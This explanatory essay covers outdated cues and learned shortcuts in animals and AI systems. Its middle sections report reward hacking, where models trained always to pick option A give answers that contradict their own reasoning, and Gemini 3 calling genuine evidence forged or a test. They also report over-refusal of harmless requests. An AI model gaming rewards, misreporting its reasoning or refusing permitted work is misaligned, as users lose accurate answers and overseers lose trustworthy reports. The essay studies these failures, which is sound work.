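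The remedy is to try the avoided option now and then. Suppose the learner tests the cue on every twentieth trial. If the cue stops working for a long time, these tests bring w down to 0.1. If the cue then starts working every time, the learner needs six successful tests to raise w above 0.5, which takes 120 trials. A learner that saw every outcome would need only six trials. Testing also loses some successes while the cue is broken, because each test gives up an alternative that works half the time. At one test in twenty, the learner loses an average of 0.025 successes per trial.

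According to Greggor and colleagues, in models, sampling an uncertain option is worthwhile when it is sometimes much better than the familiar one and the animal loses little by trying it. Animals should sample most readily if their ancestors lived where the value of options changed at a moderate rate, because if an option's value changes very fast, it will be bad again before the animal can benefit from finding it good, and if it hardly ever changes, an occasional test is enough.

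Avoiding unfamiliar food can itself be an outdated habit. A species that evolved among many poisonous prey animals benefited from leaving unfamiliar prey alone. If an edible new species arrives, the same caution keeps the animal from discovering that it is good to eat. Greggor and colleagues cite evidence that urban populations sample more before they switch foods, possibly because cities are more variable, but they present most of these ideas as predictions for others to test.

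### An agent that follows a bad guide

A learner can get through the first three steps and still fail at the last. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent earned a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one, and the correct order changed between episodes. In training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent and disappeared partway through some episodes. The agent earned no reward directly for following the bot, although a separate part of the training made its network predict where the bot was.

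The developers wanted an agent that would learn from the bot and remember the route once the bot had gone. To measure this, they compared the agent's score with the bot present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half), and absent (A_solo), where E is the bot's own score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the bot scores the same in all three conditions, so its CT is 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full = E, A_half = E/2 and A_solo = 0, which gives ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers the whole route gets 1. The finished agent scored 0.85 in unfamiliar worlds with four spheres and no obstacles. In 1,000 trials with two equally good routes, every circuit it completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

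Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it, collected repeated penalties, and on average did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its weights were fixed by then, but its memory lasted through each episode and its inputs included its past rewards, so it could in principle have responded to the penalties by leaving the bot and working out the order for itself.

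The agent's skill at following made the result worse. When Shah and colleagues turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This capability failure was fairly harmless, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero. But when the agent followed the anti-expert, it crossed difficult terrain efficiently to reach spheres that lowered its score.

The agent's training probably explains this. The bot made no navigation errors during training, so an agent that followed it closely was rarely penalized. Learning to abandon a bot that led to penalties would have added almost no reward, and the agent learned to follow the bot whether or not it was right.

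The developers had already seen signs of this. The agent followed the bot when it switched from the right route to a wrong one, and when the bot showed only a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent repeated that route alone. They also found a unit in the network's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere, regardless of the reward. This fits the idea that the agent tracked its progress along a route without checking whether the route was rewarded, but a single unit doesn't show that the rest of the network ignored reward.

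This kind of network probably doesn't lack the ability to drop the shortcut. In a simpler version of the training, with four spheres in a small, flat, empty world, the agent first learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. It then learned to remember, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to test possible orders for itself and no longer needed the bot. The developers wanted an agent that learns from others, so they eliminated this last phase by making the worlds larger as the agent improved, which kept the task too hard for it to manage alone.

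This case is stronger evidence than most demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation because nobody built the agent to fail, though it involves only one agent in one artificial game. It shows that a learner can receive a clear signal that it is failing and not use it, if using that signal never improved its results in training.

### New training that agrees with the old rule

If a model's memory isn't enough to correct a shortcut, developers can change its weights through further training. But this removes the shortcut only if the shortcut worsens the model's performance on the new data, and often it doesn't.

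*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an image network in which one part had learned to respond to the text printed in the corner of chest X-rays. After the researchers trained the whole network further on medical images, it still relied on the text for 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. Across the whole set, the share of images where the network used this shortcut rose from 61.5% to 62.5%.

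The text was also a useful cue in the new data because, like the metal token in the pneumonia scans, it correlated with the hospital's disease rate. Reading it improved the network's predictions, so training did not discourage it. The new data added thousands of examples, but none of them contradicted the shortcut.

### What a second goal leaves behind

Brown and Young tested what happens when the new training does change the goal. They trained 298 agents in random 8-by-8 mazes, in stages of 3 million steps each. An agent earned +1 for reaching its target and received a small penalty for each step that didn't reach it. Of these agents, 108 trained on one target or on two in sequence, and the other 190 trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of the mazes.

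The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. They used the agent's choices to give each object a single score, and these scores predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the scoring, excluding near-ties. The preferences were therefore consistent enough to ask how training had shaped them.

Training on a second target did not erase the preference for the first. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. To confirm this, Brown and Young compared agents whose first target had a certain colour or shape with agents trained identically except for that feature. The feature's value stayed much higher in the agents that had once trained on it, even though their second target lacked it.

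The old preferences also affected what the agents learned next. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. The first agent's preference for red had strengthened instead. As in gradient starvation, when an agent can already succeed using one feature, it learns little about another. So when two targets shared a feature, reversing the order in which the agent trained on them could change its final preferences considerably.

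### A model of the leftover preferences

Brown and Young account for these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It ignores the 4.8 million weights of the actual network and describes each agent with just ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. In its simplest form, each number w is the value of one feature, and an object's value is the sum for its colour and its shape:

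v = w(colour) + w(shape)

The probability that the agent goes to the object, when the only other choice is to reach nothing, is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training raises the values of the target's features, because that makes the agent more likely to reach it. Each update is proportional to

(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

where τ is a constant that represents how much randomness remains in the agent's choices. The updates stop when v reaches 1/τ. They also change only the features that the current target has.

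If 1/τ is 1, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn, then training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 1, and the two features share the increase equally.

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

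In the second row, the second stage doesn't change the values of blue or diamond, so the agent values its old target exactly as much as its new one. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.50 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training adds only another 0.50, split equally between red and the cross shape. The shape ends up with 0.25, half of what it gets when the agent trains on the red cross alone.

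In the third row, the red diamond is worth 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, while the red cross is worth 1.00. According to the model, training on the new target has made the old one more attractive, and the agent would now prefer the diamond to the cross it has just learned to reach.

In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted the model to their agents and found strengths of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. With these values, training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the object's value on its shape, and training on a black cross puts 87% there. Shape therefore usually outweighed colour, unlike in the 2022 maze.

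With only 57 fitted constants shared by all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% right, so earlier training matters. A version given both targets but not their order got 87.1%. Order has a real effect, but it explains little of the overall variation in the agents' preferences.

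The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem that a learned preference resists correction. In the basic version, the old preference survived because the second stage contained only the new target. An agent that still valued blue diamonds never encountered one, so it never lost reward by pursuing one. Similarly, an animal's fear of a harmless food survives if the animal never eats it.

The model predicts a different result if the old target is present but earns no reward. In that case, training lowers the value of the old target's features in proportion to how often the agent would choose it. This correction shrinks as the agent learns to stop choosing it, so some of the old value could remain.

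These results come from small mazes, one network design and one training method, with at most two training stages. Each agent had only one training run, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for that. Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken the old preferences. Large language models go through more stages on far more varied data, and ten numbers may not be enough to describe the lasting effects of those stages.

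### Always option A

A language model can learn a leftover rule of the same kind. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained some models with the correct answer always at option A and others with the answers shuffled. Every reward in both groups was factually correct. The only difference was that a model in the first group could get full marks by choosing A without doing any maths.

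They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. After training on shuffled answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training on problems whose answer was always A, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, always-A training reduced accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the share of A answers from 26% to 94%.

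The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, mostly kept solving the problems instead of taking the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the 8-billion-weight Llama model took the shortcut and is larger than the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Perhaps a simpler rule offers less benefit when a model already solves nearly every problem, but the study did not isolate the cause.

Some of the models that chose option A could still do the maths. In one problem, juice box A costs 4 dollars, B costs 5 dollars more than A, and C costs 7 dollars more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5 3B worked out that B and C cost 9 and 11 dollars and that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D. It then answered with option A, which was 3.

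Mishra and colleagues counted such cases by extracting the last number from the model's reasoning and comparing it with the right answer. The table gives the share of all test problems where the reasoning reached the right number but the model chose a wrong option. The last column shows this share after the researchers trained the always-A models for another 200 steps on shuffled answers.

| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | After 200 shuffled steps |
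|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

A second count used another language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the right answer. It gave higher figures, including 66% for Qwen2.5 3B after always-A training. The judge also found such cases in 11% of the answers from the 1.5-billion-weight model trained on shuffled answers, so part of its count may be error. By both counts, always-A training made the mismatch much more common in several models.

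These models could still solve the problems but had stopped using the result to choose their answer. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format of the answer, not on whether the letter agreed with the reasoning. The order of training may have increased the mismatch between reasoning and answer. The models were trained first to give only a letter, then to give the letter before the reasoning, and finally to reason first. In the first two stages, the written reasoning could not have influenced the choice.

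### Why the recovery was uneven

The 200 extra steps contradicted the shortcut, because the correct answer was now often B, C or D and a model that always chose A lost the reward on those problems. Some models quickly returned to normal, but others kept choosing A too often, even on maths problems. Results for the same model also varied between training runs.

The training method may be partly responsible. Mishra and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The adjustment for answer i depends on its advantage,

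advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. It makes no difference whether all the answers were right or all were wrong.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that advantage collapse affected 28% to 45% of training batches when models of various sizes learned to solve maths problems. Ordinary measures such as accuracy don't reveal it. Across 245 training runs, its frequency early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy, although a model given problems that are too hard for it would have both frequent collapse and low accuracy anyway.

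A model that nearly always chooses A should be especially prone to this. Suppose it writes eight answers to each question and chooses A 99% of the time. All eight answers will be A on about 92% of questions (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). Those answers are either all right or all wrong, so they give the model no information about which letter to choose. Even if the correct option is B, the model doesn't try it and so can't learn that B is rewarded. The delta-rule learner that has stopped testing a cue has the same problem.

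The calculation also suggests why recovery might start slowly and then speed up. If the share of A answers falls to 90%, the probability of eight identical answers drops to 43%, and many more questions become informative. A model that gets past the early stage within 200 steps could recover almost completely, while another has barely begun. But Mishra and colleagues did not measure how many groups had identical answers, so this explanation is untested.

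It also doesn't explain what happened outside maths. The researchers gave the models 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 24% to 32% of them after shuffled training and on 72% to 80% after always-A training, although neither kind of training included such questions. After the recovery steps, two of its three training runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions. Two runs of Llama 3.2 3B chose A on 76% and 72%.

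With only 50 questions, the difference between 80% and 84% is two answers, so the recovery steps probably didn't make the habit worse. But there is no sign that they reduced it in those two Qwen runs. The always-A rule had spread from maths to other subjects better than the correction did. The models may have learned an exception for maths questions, where they look at the options, and kept the old rule for everything else. In Brown and Young's mazes, a preference also survived where the new training did not test it.

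The habit of choosing A could extend even to a question about careers in which option A was to earn money by killing people and option B was to earn it through honest work. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 4% of 50 attempts before training, in 84% after always-A training, and in 70% after recovery. When the researchers swapped the two options, it never chose killing at any stage. The model was therefore choosing by position, regardless of what the option said, rather than favouring violence. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

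Mishra and colleagues made the shortcut as easy as possible by making one letter the right answer every time. Real training data will rarely contain such a perfect cue. All of their models were also small by 2026 standards. The recovery training lasted only 200 steps and used only maths problems, so longer or more varied training might have removed the rest of the habit. But a developer who tested a recovered model only on maths could have found its accuracy restored and missed that it still chose A on most other questions.

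## How do language models act on cues from a world that has moved on?

A released language model's weights stay fixed while dates, software and facts change. Major updates are rare (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025), and until the next one, only the model's input text can correct it. That text includes the user's message, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any search results.

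Many outdated answers come from missing information rather than outdated cues. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed treatment or protection. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Its training data seem to end in 2023, so they would not include this change.

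One way to tell whether a model lacks information or is following an outdated cue is to give it the missing fact. Its behaviour should change if it only lacked information, but some of the old behaviour should persist if it is following the cue. The test isn't perfect, because a model can have good reasons to doubt what a user tells it.

### The wrong year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, which reprints a TechCrunch report, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and cited supposed signs of fakery in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had not switched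 on the model's search tool. Once he did, it looked up the news, corrected the date and apologised.

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the usual explanation that language models depend entirely on their training data and the tools connected to them. This explains why Gemini 3 assumed it was 2024, but not why it rejected the evidence. Karpathy had already shown it search results, and it accepted similar results only when they came through its own search tool. A cautious person might also trust their own search over a stranger's screenshots, but the model went further and claimed to find signs of forgery in genuine images.

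Users had reported similar behaviour in the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user found that the model gave the right date in Google's web app, where it has tools, but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Another user shared a security camera picture, and the model responded that the year on it was wrong. The user eventually got the model to agree that the picture came from the future, but it still gave the current date as April 2024 and responded that the user was somehow sending it information from 2025.

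Search does not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 wrote before answering questions about current events. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the search results, dated 2026, as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". When another question came with the date 12 February 2026, the model treated the date as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, so the main drawback was wasted time and computation.

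An outdated cue could explain this. In text collected up to 2024, almost any description of events in 2026 was a forecast, a story or a made-up example. Treating events dated after 2024 as unreal was therefore a reliable rule during training, but it stopped being reliable as time passed. No one has checked this explanation against Gemini's training data. Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants misleading text for the model to read, and a commenter on the post suggests that this training may make a model suspicious of any strange claim. Both explanations rest on a few conversations that users shared because they found them striking. The written reasoning is also weak evidence of what determined the answers, as it was for the models that always chose option A.

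### Knowing the year and using it

A controlled study from August 2026 gives better evidence. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to have the model continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and see which verb it favoured. "Was" or "were" implies that the year is over, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is not. The year implied by verb tense is the first year y for which

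P(past verb | "In y there") < P(present or future verb | "In y there")

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 13 models that had completed only this stage, the year they treated as the present was on average within about ten months of the end of their training data. The year a model states when asked comes from later training on example conversations. Before that later training, the answers of OLMo2 1B, a model with a billion weights, varied with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time. Adding a constant, such as 200, to every year in the example conversations moved the stated year by the same amount.

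They then put a sentence giving the current year in the system prompt and tried 351 different years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2 1B that had trained with such sentences stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time. Its verb tense matched the new year only 1.7% of the time, and the year implied by its tense never left the range 2019 to 2030. Newer models gave mixed results:

| Model | States the year in the prompt | Uses the matching verb tense |
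|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Lack of information can't explain the Qwen results, because these models could state the year and still chose verbs that did not fit it. The case also meets the three conditions for an outdated cue: a year number reliably indicated tense when people wrote the training text, the right tense changed as time passed, and the models kept using the old tense.

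The percentages probably overstate the practical problem. Only an exact match counted as a success, so a model whose tense was a year off failed. Most of the target years were also far from the present, and a model has had little reason to learn to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. When the researchers told OLMo2 1B that it was 2029, its tense did match. The study also did not test whether the wrong tense leads to wrong decisions.

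Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights of OLMo2 1B to change its verb tense. For all eight target years, the year implied by its tense moved to within six years of the target, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the current year. A developer who checks the date only by asking for it would therefore miss an error in tense, and fixing the tense would not fix the stated date.

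Models can also use information that is too recent for the date in a prompt. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer as of an earlier date, for example to describe Twitter as it was in 2015. Models often mentioned later events, such as Elon Musk's purchase of the company. They did so less when told to use only information from before the date than when told to assume it was today's date. Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after. The models had all the information they needed, so the failure was in how they used it. The slightly looser wording of "assume today is" may explain some of the first difference, but it can't explain the effect of position.

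### When a model misjudges its own cut-off

A model that knew when its training data ended could at least be cautious about later events. Pęzik and colleagues tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have answered them before the event. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find dates after which the average score dropped sharply. Some models' scores dropped twice, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods.

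| Model | Cut-off the model states | Cut-off the developer states | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
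| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its knowledge cut-off as September 2021, two years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it overcautious about what it claims to know, or that it is simply bad at judging itself. But September 2021 was the correct cut-off for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two other models in the study, gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5, also give that date although their knowledge extends further. All three may instead have learned the date from text written by or about older models. If so, their stated cut-off is left over from an earlier period, but the study did not test this.

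Models also differ in what they do when their knowledge runs out. After its last measured drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of questions. Gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%, and its average score was 0.19 out of 2. Its wrong answers come from a lack of information, but its failure to say so is a separate problem.

### Functions that have been replaced

Programs rely on libraries of ready-made functions. When maintainers deprecate a function, it usually still works, but they advise against using it and may later remove it. A model trained on years of older programs may keep calling it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 wrote were to deprecated functions. Missing information alone could explain this, since a model can't use a replacement it has never seen.

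In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models write code when told that a library has changed. They collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models with earlier training cut-offs to write a short program using each changed function. Every prompt briefly described the change, for example that SciPy had removed its histogram function and that programmers should use NumPy's instead.

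| What the model received | Programs that made some use of the change | Share of those programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 75% | 43% |
| Description and full documentation | 93% | 66% |

Asking models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of code that ran to about 74%. Most of the improvement came from the documentation, so a lack of information caused much of the original failure. But telling CodeLlama 13B that a function had changed was apparently not enough to make it change its code. For removed functions, the brief description named the replacement, but the model used it in only 16% of cases, compared with 89% with the documentation.

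When models had all the help available, few of their programs still relied on an old function. Of 2,970 attempts, 195 ignored the change completely. Another language model classified 16% of those as using only the old function, which is about 32 programs, or 1% of all attempts. A further 42% of the 195 left out what the change required, and some of these may also have come from old habits. Including all of them would keep the total below 4% of attempts.

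Models struggled most with functions that kept their name but changed in other ways, such as the inputs they take. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that used such functions ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what the model remembers. Unlike a function with a new name, a modified one looks the same as it did in training, like the hot bearings in the factory example.

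The study used older models because newer ones might have seen the changes in training. Newer models would probably do better. But the study's prompts pointed out each change, which users rarely do. An assistant that runs its own code will get an error if a function is gone, but a deprecated function usually still works, so running the code may not reveal the problem. Search may not help either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still failed a task in which the right function depended on the library version, though this is a single example the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

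### Harmless words that set off refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some models then also refuse harmless requests that sound similar, such as how to blow up a balloon. Certain words nearly always came with harmful intent in the training examples but usually don't in ordinary use, so the cue can fail even though the outside world hasn't changed. Missing information probably doesn't explain these refusals, since the word "balloon" is in the request.

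Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether single words can become cues. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. Every response to a harmful request explained what was wrong with it. Only the responses to the roughly 51 harmful requests that contained a chosen word also began with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". The researchers trained one version for each of five words, then asked every version 50 harmless questions about each word. The middle column below averages the four versions that had learned to refuse on a different word.

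| Word in the harmless question | Answered after training on other words | Answered after training on this word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 83% | 76% |
| Money | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 66% | 52% |
| Shoot | 89% | 72% |

The differences for "kill" and "money" amount to about three questions each, so neither is strong evidence alone. But all five differences go in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

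The stock phrase also made the model refuse more harmless questions. A model that learned from explanations alone answered 71% of the harmless questions in one standard test, compared with 39% when every explanation followed a stock refusal. Replacing the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" still lowered the figure to 44%, so the repetition may matter as much as the wording. The researchers suggest that a fixed opening encourages the model to rely on superficial features of the request.

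Longer stretches of harmless wording can have the same effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless requests. After being trained to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, it refused 71%. Refusals fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the harmless requests to be less like the training examples.

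More ordinary data did little to prevent this. In a separate comparison, a model trained with about 22,000 general examples still refused 96% of school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples that used wording from the harmful ones instead, it refused 1% of the problems. Those examples directly contradicted the shortcut, while the general examples apparently did so too rarely.

Extra information can even make refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more often when the prompt mentioned legal authority, and cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. If the models had refused only because they lacked evidence that a request was legitimate, mentioning authority should have reduced refusals. But people make false claims of authority to get around safety training, so a model could have learned to distrust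 such claims for good reason.

Some refusals may not come from the language model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about biological research at three levels of risk, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models contained the same kind of reason. Changing the system prompt moved these models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested. Weidener and colleagues conclude that these refusals probably depend on how users access the models rather than on the weights. This would be the case if a separate filter screened the requests. Such a filter can also rely on shortcuts, but retraining the language model would not correct them.

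### A shortcut from ten examples

A prompt can also create a shortcut. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older Google DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, a prompt of ten short conversations about sums with unknown values. In each one, the computer asked the user for exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. The researchers then tested Gopher on sums with zero to three unknowns.

Gopher correctly handled problems with one and three unknowns, so it hadn't simply learned to ask two questions. But when the sum was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. It did this even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

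The ten examples fitted both "ask only about unknowns" and "always ask something first" equally well, because none had zero unknowns. Gopher's weights stayed the same throughout, so a fixed model can pick up a new shortcut within a single conversation. The shortcut should disappear when the prompt is removed. An eleventh example with no unknowns might have prevented it, though the researchers did not report trying this.

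### Mistaking reality for a test

The Gemini excerpts raise the more serious possibility that a model might take harmful actions because it mistakes real events for a test and believes nobody will get hurt. The excerpts don't show this happening, since they come from ordinary questions about the news. They also suggest that the mistake alone would not fully explain such actions, because Gemini 3 usually still gave a reasonable answer after treating the events as fiction in its reasoning.

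## Is this the same as a measure failing once it becomes a target?

Goodhart's law usually appears as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. An outdated cue also used to indicate a goal and no longer does, but for a different reason. A measure fails as a target because people or systems act on it, whereas the African penguins' cue failed even though the penguins did nothing to remove the fish.

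In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give the most general account of measures that stop working once they become targets. They call this proxy failure and find it in economics, education, machine learning, ecology and the brain.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for each dead rat. Deliveries rose fast, but there seemed to be as many rats underground as before. The bodies piled up, so the officials instead offered everyone in the city one cent per tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon people saw live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps released to breed. Other residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers let their worthless rats go, and the city's rat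 population surged.

John and colleagues describe every such case with four terms. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, a measurable output that stands in for the goal. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the people who brought in rats, and the proxy was the number of tails. An agent is anything the regulator rewards or selects, conscious or not. When peahens choose mates by their plumage, the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, and plumage is a proxy for the quality of the offspring.

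Regulators use proxies for much the same reason that animals use cues. The officials could not run a continuous census of rats, and even with a perfect census they would not have known whom to pay. Regulators also can't foresee every consequence of agents' actions, and they need something like a single number to rank options.

According to John and colleagues, two conditions together put pressure on a proxy to drift away from its goal:

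- Agents gain or lose according to the proxy. The more they have at stake, the stronger the pressure.
- The system is complex enough to contain many ways of producing the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal.

The Hanoi rat bounty met both conditions. Killing a wild rat produced a tail and reduced the number of rats, but residents could also get tails by cutting them off live rats or by breeding rats, which didn't reduce the number. Blocking the rats' holes would have produced no tails, however well it worked. The bounty paid the same for every tail, so residents had a reason to use whichever method was easiest.

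The proxy can therefore rise while progress toward the goal declines. Suppose 90 of the first 100 tails came from dead wild rats, but only 10 of a later 1,000 did. The city would be paying ten times as much for a ninth of the dead rats, and a tail's reliability as a sign of a dead wild rat would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.01.

Pressure doesn't always make a proxy fail. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that agents can't fake them. Others inflate but stay informative, as when every student's grades rise and the best students still have the highest. The regulator may also be under pressure. A company whose managers reward the wrong numbers for too long will go bankrupt, which limits how far the numbers can drift from profit.

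### Why any learned proxy can break

In one passage, John and colleagues connect proxy failure with outdated cues. A proxy can only reflect a finite set of environments, which are those an organism's ancestors evolved in or those an AI system was trained in. The number of possible future environments is unlimited, and in some of them the proxy will no longer track the goal. They conclude that even random change should tend to separate the two. Optimising the proxy makes this more likely, because it steers the search towards environments where they separate. For example, a bounty on rat tails in Hanoi led people to farm rats, which random change was very unlikely to cause.

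The stronger argument for the claim about random change is that learners adopt cues that have worked unusually well. If a cue has been right 95% of the time, a change can lower its accuracy by far more than it can raise it. The number of possible environments is a weaker argument, because most of them may never occur and many changes leave the link between a cue and its goal intact.

A small calculation shows how much difference the search can make. Suppose that one in ten methods of producing a proxy does nothing for the goal, and that these methods also produce the most. A random switch to a new method lands on a useless one 10% of the time. An agent that tries 20 methods at random and keeps the most productive will end up with a useless one if it has tried any at all, and the probability of that is

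1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The result depends on the assumption that the useless methods produce the most. John and colleagues observe that actions that raise only the proxy often seem easier, as they were in Hanoi. They also expect more complex systems to contain more such actions, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

### Would the link have broken anyway?

To tell an outdated cue from a failed target, we can ask whether the link between the cue and its goal would have broken if nobody had acted on the cue. For the penguins it would have, because fishing and a changing climate would have removed the sardines even if no penguin had swum towards cold green water. In Hanoi the link would have held, since nobody would have farmed rats for their tails without a bounty.

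The answer is also no for the simulated agent that fells trees faster than they regrow. But that agent broke the link between cue and goal by becoming good at its task, whereas the residents of Hanoi broke it by producing the cue without the goal. So it also helps to ask whether anyone or anything gains by producing the cue alone.

The same questions help sort the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these variants.

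**Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus some error, so the options with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the error are independent, follow normal distributions and have an average of zero, then

expected goal = proxy × (variance of goal) / (variance of goal + variance of error)

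When value and error have equal variances, an option that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2. The link between score and value is as strong as it was before. Someone who knows the two variances can correct for the overestimate.

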